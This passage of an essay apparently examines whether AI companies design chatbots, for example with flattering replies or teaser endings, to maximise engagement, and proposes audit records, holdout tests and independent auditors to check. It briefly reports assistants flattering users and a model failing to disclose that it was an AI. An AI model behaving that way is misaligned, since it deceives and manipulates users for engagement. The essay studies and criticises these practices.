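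A company also can't excuse a harm just by saying it was a side effect. The doctrine requires the good to be large enough to justify the harm. Plausible versions also require people to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, who wrote about the ethics of war, argues that people must also be willing to give something up to reduce the harm. For an AI company, this could mean adding a prompt that helps users learn, even though some will leave because of it.

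Motive still matters for choosing a remedy. If a company flattered its users by mistake, showing it the evidence may be enough. If it flattered them to keep them using the product, it has a reason to replace a banned tactic with one the rule doesn't mention, and regulators would need to check its later releases more closely. Motive is also part of the critics' charge, so anyone who says that companies deliberately make people dependent has to show more than negligence.

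People may also infer that an outcome was intended because they disapprove of it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, most people said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, most said he had not helped it intentionally, though he was equally indifferent in both cases. People who dislike what chatbots do to pupils may likewise be too quick to conclude that a company wanted those effects. One precaution is to write down the probabilities for each explanation before looking at the evidence.

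### Would any popular product fail the tests?

Companies can also object that the evidence used to prove an engagement motive would prove one for every successful product. People use search engines every day and would find it hard to give them up, and the makers count their users and know that people remember fewer facts as a result.

The objection is sound against anyone who relies only on return visits and on what the company knew, but it is weaker against the other tests. The definition in *The AI Genie Phenomenon* requires use against the person's will, and a person who looks up a train time and leaves has done what they wanted. To separate good products from exploitative ones, *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) compares a feature with its standard version. A dark pattern lacks something the standard version provides, and the difference benefits the owner at the user's expense.

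A teaser ending meets both conditions if a standard answer would have included the information the teaser leaves out. A direct answer meets neither, at least for someone who wanted an answer. But this depends on the standard. A tutor for schoolchildren might be expected to get the pupil to try first, and an immediate solution would then fall short. *Beyond Dark Patterns* suggests that designers choose the standard appropriate to the context and that regulators compare and promote standards, so a company that sells its assistant to schools could face a stricter standard there than for its general product.

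Critics' tests for manipulation are too strict if they would classify a spell-checker as manipulative. Many people would write worse without a spell-checker, and its maker wants them to keep using it, but nobody accuses it of manipulation. It doesn't hint at further corrections to get people to stay longer.

### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can already test for extra use and examine the settings. For the rest, they need records that only the companies have. The most useful would be a short file on each major change to how an assistant replies, with:

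- the reason for the change, and the metrics and thresholds that staff chose before the test
- the results, including any measure of what users gained
- objections from staff or testers, and who overruled them
- the products that received the change, and any differences in their system prompts
- earlier research on likely harms, including studies that the company stopped or did not publish

Staff should write down the reason and thresholds before a launch, because almost any launch can look principled afterwards. But a company might respond to this requirement by recording less. One answer, based on Bant's approach, is to make the company prove that a lasting default was a mistake, so that missing records would hurt its case.

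Companies could also leave a feature switched off for a small random group of users. One in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.2 million people. If closing offers are useful, people without them should finish fewer tasks or have to return with questions the offers would have covered. If the offers only prolong conversations, people without them should get as much done with fewer messages. For direct answers, the company would also have to test learners without the assistant, because message counts don't measure what people learned.

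An independent auditor could check the files and run these comparisons without publishing trade secrets. The conclusions would have to be public, apparently unlike the audit reports in Meta's settlement with the states. The auditor should also keep some test conversations secret, as Huang and colleagues do, so that developers can't train on them.

One overall score per company would not be enough. Huang and colleagues found in their audit that Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower overall violation rate than Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16 percentage points higher. They therefore recommend checking each kind of behaviour at every release, including in later turns of a conversation. *Just Ask for a Table* warns that a published rate is hard to reproduce from a paper's description alone, partly because a model can reply differently each time. Auditors would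 need to publish their exact prompts and scoring rules for the conversations they don't keep secret, and run each test many times.

For the teaser endings, such a file would show whether the phrasing came from training or a system prompt, and what happened to message counts and return visits when the phrasing appeared. It would also show whether anyone at OpenAI had seen those numbers before the complaints began.
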